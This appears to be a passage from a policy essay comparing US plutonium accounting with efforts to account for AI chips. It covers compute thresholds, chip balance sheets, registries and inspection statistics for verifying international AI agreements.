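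Fetter expected this to be accurate to about 10%, which is more useful for a small program than a large one. A production reactor makes about one gram of plutonium per megawatt-day, so running one at 100 megawatts for 300 days would make 30 kilograms. A 10% error would be 3 kilograms, less than half a significant quantity. For the 103 tons that the United States produced, a 10% error would be about 1,300 significant quantities. The method also can't show whether a reactor's neutrons produced plutonium or tritium, another weapons material.

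For highly enriched uranium (HEU), Fetter proposed testing the uranium left over from enrichment, or tails. A ton of tails could result from making either 5.5 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium or 220 kilograms of reactor fuel, but weapons-grade production leaves about 11% less of a rare isotope, uranium-234, in the tails. The uranium-234 content of natural ore can vary by more than 10%, so inspectors would need to know where the ore came from. A country could also hide the incriminating tails, though not easily on a large scale. Concealing a tenth of American HEU production would mean hiding 100,000 tons of tails.

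A used AI chip carries no comparable record. Its condition might show that it has run hard for years, but not whether it was used to train a model or to answer customers' questions. Inspectors who arrived after a training run would have to rely on logs and electricity bills, the kind of records Fetter wanted to check.

### The plutonium that the books can't explain

*The United States Plutonium Balance, 1944–2009* (U.S. Department of Energy, 2012) shows how well a government can track its own plutonium stock when it has full access to the records and the material. The figures below come from that report.

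| Entry, 1944 to 2009 | Metric tons |
|---|---|
| Produced or acquired | 111.7 |
| Removed, including waste, weapons tests and decay | −14.0 |
| Classified transfers and rounding | +0.1 |
| Inventory difference | −2.4 |
| Held in September 2009 | 95.4 |

The inventory difference is the gap between the amount recorded in the books and the amount found in a physical inventory. The 2.4 tons equal 300 significant quantities of 8 kilograms each, or 600 using the Department of Energy's figure of 4 kilograms.

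The U.S. Department of Energy's *Plutonium Removals*, a chapter of its 1996 account, attributes such differences to material left in equipment, poor measurements of waste, spills and clerical errors, so the difference does not mean that anyone stole the plutonium. About two-thirds of it arose before the late 1960s, when reactor calculations and measurements were less accurate. The total difference was 2.8 tons in the 1996 account and fell to 2.4 because workers recovered 0.4 tons while clearing out two old sites.

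Most of the remainder is probably in waste. By 2009 the department had recorded 7.8 tons as discarded, but it estimated that its waste contained 9.7 tons. The extra 1.9 tons would explain most of the inventory difference. The Institute for Policy Studies' *Plutonium Wastes from the US Nuclear Weapons Complex* gives a higher estimate of 12.7 tons. If that is right, the waste contains 4.9 tons more than the department recorded, about twice the inventory difference, and the United States must have produced more plutonium than its records show.

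### What owners can do with compute

Each bomb uses up part of a stock of fissile material, whereas chips that have trained one model can train another. The size of a stock of compute therefore limits how fast its owner can train models, but not how many they can eventually train. A cluster of 162,000 H100e could train a model on the scale of Grok 4 in 90 days, or four such models in a year. Its owner could also split it into 25 clusters, train a GPT-4-scale model on each, and then recombine the clusters.

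A finished model is also a file that its developer can copy, and it is separate from the chips used to train it. Dismantling a warhead and locking up its plutonium removes a weapon, but dismantling a cluster leaves every model trained on it intact.

Renting makes it harder to tell who can use a stock of chips. Plutonium is of little use to anyone who doesn't physically have it, but a developer can use chips in another country. When SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic, the chips changed users without leaving Memphis. A list of who owned which chips on a given date would soon be a poor guide to what each developer could do.

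Compute also loses its value faster. In the American account, radioactive decay removed only 0.5 of 111.7 tons in 65 years, whereas AI chips probably last three to six years. Their value relative to the world's stock falls even sooner. If that stock grows 2.5-fold a year, an owner who has 10% of it and stops buying will have 4% after one year and 1.6% after two, even if every chip still works.

Better designs can get more out of a given stock in both cases. Estimates of the plutonium needed for a bomb can differ between 4 and 8 kilograms, depending on the builder's assumed skill. But the IAEA still uses the significant quantities it published in 1980, and AI methods change far more quickly. For example, if improved algorithms halved the computation needed for a given result each year, a task that takes 162,000 H100e today would take about 20,000 in three years.

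Plutonium, like compute, has civilian uses. According to IPFM, about 430 of the world's 570 tons of separated plutonium are not available for weapons. Much of this is civilian, and the rest is covered by promises not to use it in weapons. Inspectors can seal a container of plutonium and check later that nobody has opened it. AI chips are in constant use, mostly for commercial work, so sealing them would stop that work as well as any frontier training. The same chip can serve a bank in the morning and help train a frontier model in the afternoon.

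### A compute threshold as a significant quantity

A defender of the comparison could reply that the significant quantity is only a convention, and that compute could have one too. The IAEA chose 8 kilograms of plutonium as a round number to help decide how often to inspect, without claiming that this amount always makes exactly one bomb. Regulators could similarly choose a number of chips above which a cluster deserves attention, even if the number of models it could train is uncertain.

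This is a good argument for a threshold, but a threshold for chips also needs a time limit. The next table shows how many H100e a run requires at 16-bit precision and 40% utilization.

| Time allowed | GPT-4-scale run | Grok-4-scale run |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 19,500 | 487,000 |
| 90 days | 6,500 | 162,000 |
| 1 year | 1,600 | 40,000 |

Someone with a quarter of the chips can do the same training by running them four times as long, but waiting does not make up for having only a quarter of the plutonium needed for a bomb. A threshold of 162,000 H100e would therefore miss a cluster of 100,000 H100e that could train a Grok-4-scale model in under five months.

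Regulators could lower the threshold to account for slow training runs. They wouldn't have to account for very slow ones, because a developer who took three years to train a model would finish long after competitors had built something better. Accounting for runs of up to a year seems reasonable, which puts the threshold for a Grok-4-scale run at 40,000 H100e.

Keeping the threshold up to date would be harder. Moore notes that if the IAEA halved its significant quantity for plutonium, it would have to inspect about twice as often, so any change has large costs and becomes a political dispute. A compute threshold meant to track a fixed level of capability might have to fall every year or two, and each reduction would put more clusters above it. A threshold meant to track the frontier would have to rise as developers trained larger models. Regulators would have to choose between these aims,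 since no single number of chips can serve both.

A compute threshold can therefore decide which clusters to inspect, but it can't turn a stock of chips into a number of AI systems.

### A balance sheet for chips

The plutonium account has a simple equivalent for a country's AI chips:

unaccounted for = produced − exported − retired − located

Imports are added to production. In this invented example, the percentages are 90% ranges and the errors are independent.

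| Entry | H100e | Uncertainty | In H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Produced or imported | 10,000,000 | ±5% | ±500,000 |
| Exported | 2,000,000 | ±10% | ±200,000 |
| Retired | 200,000 | ±50% | ±100,000 |
| Located | 7,500,000 | ±2% | ±150,000 |
| Unaccounted for | 300,000 | | ±570,000 |

An estimated 300,000 H100e are missing, but the range runs from −270,000 to 870,000, so there may be no missing chips at all. 300,000 H100e would be enough for almost two Grok-4-scale training runs in 90 days. The range is wide because the estimate is a small difference between large numbers. Finding every chip in the country would not narrow it much, since most of the uncertainty comes from production and imports.

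Such a gap is very weak evidence of a secret cluster. Suppose all honest owners' chips have been counted, and an analyst thinks there is a 5% chance that the country is hiding 162,000 H100e. If the errors follow a bell curve, a gap of 300,000 is only 1.3 times as likely with the hidden cluster as without it. The analyst should raise that estimate from 5% to between 6% and 7%.

In practice the evidence would be even weaker, because the analyst will not have found all the honest owners' chips. Epoch AI's database of data centers covers only about 46% of the world's AI compute, and most of the rest is presumably at ordinary sites the database misses. Other chips are in warehouses, on trucks or still without electricity.

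Even a very good account of the whole world's compute would have a margin of error big enough to hide large clusters. The next table applies various errors to the estimated stock of 43 million H100e in September 2026.

| Error in the total | H100e | Grok-4-scale clusters | GPT-4-scale clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 43,000 | 0.3 | 7 |
| 1% | 430,000 | 2.7 | 66 |
| 2.5% | 1,075,000 | 6.6 | 165 |
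| 25% | 10,750,000 | 66 | 1,650 |

The clusters are large enough to finish one run in 90 days. The 2.5% figure is the inventory difference in the 1996 plutonium account as a share of American production, and 25% is close to the uncertainty in today's estimates of the world's stock. Totals alone could rule out a single hidden Grok-4-scale cluster only if their error were below 0.4%.

Nuclear accountants face an even stricter requirement. The United States would have needed an accuracy of 0.007% to be sure that no significant quantity was missing from its 111.7 tons of plutonium. It never came close, and it relied on guards, inspections and investigations to make theft unlikely. Chips are easier to account for because they don't get stuck inside pipes as plutonium does, and an owner with good records can count them exactly. Most of the department's explanations for missing plutonium would not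 apply to chips.

### Registries and declared inventories

The obvious way to improve the balance is to record every chip when it is made and every time it changes hands. *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes monitoring the supply chain so that nobody can amass many untracked chips. The chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model they were training, and developers would keep enough information to show inspectors how training produced each snapshot. Together, these would provide by design the kind of lasting record that Fetter found in reactor parts.

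A register makes random inspections powerful. If an owner has secretly moved a fraction d of its declared chips, and an inspector asks to see n chips at random, the chance of noticing at least one missing chip is

1 − (1 − d)^n

Suppose the owner has declared a million H100s. If 162,000 are missing, an inspector who checks 17 has a 95% chance of discovering it. If only 6,500 are missing, enough for a GPT-4-scale run in 90 days, the same chance requires about 460 checks. This assumes the owner can't show the inspector a substitute, so each chip needs an identity that is hard to forge.

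Inspecting declared chips does not reveal chips that were never registered. To catch those, the register has to start where chips are made and cover every factory. TSMC packages most of the world's AI chips, so it would be a natural place to start, but other companies now do some of this work, and Huawei would be unlikely to join a register run by the United States. If packaging companies recorded every serial number, investigators could look for particular missing chips instead of arguing about a difference between two totals.

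Chips sold before the register began would be another gap. If it began in September 2026, 43 million H100e would already be in use. At the current growth rate, these would make up only about 6% of the world's stock after three years, but many of them would last for years. Owners could declare them voluntarily or under a legal duty, though inspectors would have no factory records to check the declarations against.

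The proposals also apply only above a minimum size. Shavit's leaves out consumer devices, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) considers only work that uses thousands of high-end chips. If inspectors could find every cluster above 5,000 H100e, a hidden cluster just below that size could still train a GPT-4-scale model in about four months, though a Grok-4-scale model would take eight years. A system with that limit would therefore help against training at the frontier but do almost nothing against training at the scale of GPT-4.

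Baker and coauthors describe six layers of checks, including security features built into chips, separate monitoring devices, and programs for whistleblowers, so that verification does not depend on chip counts alone. If one layer fails, another may still catch the violation. They acknowledge that nobody has yet built or thoroughly tested much of the technology, and that it needs safeguards against abuse. A government that could see where every chip was and how it was being used would have a great deal of power over companies and its own citizens. Companies would also worry about revealing their models and customers.

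*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) concluded that, with enough preparation, checking compliance on AI would be no harder than the problems countries had managed in nuclear arms control. It recommended starting with an incomplete system that countries could quickly extend if they later agreed to do more. This seems sensible for a register, because every month of delay adds millions of H100e with no record of where they went.

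Recent nuclear history is less encouraging about declarations. The New START treaty, under which the United States and Russia exchanged data on their deployed long-range weapons, expired in February 2026 without a replacement. Britain announced in 2021 that it would stop publishing the size of its nuclear stockpile. Kristensen and Korda find that nuclear-armed countries are generally becoming less open about their arsenals. AI companies that now publish chip counts voluntarily could stop just as easily.
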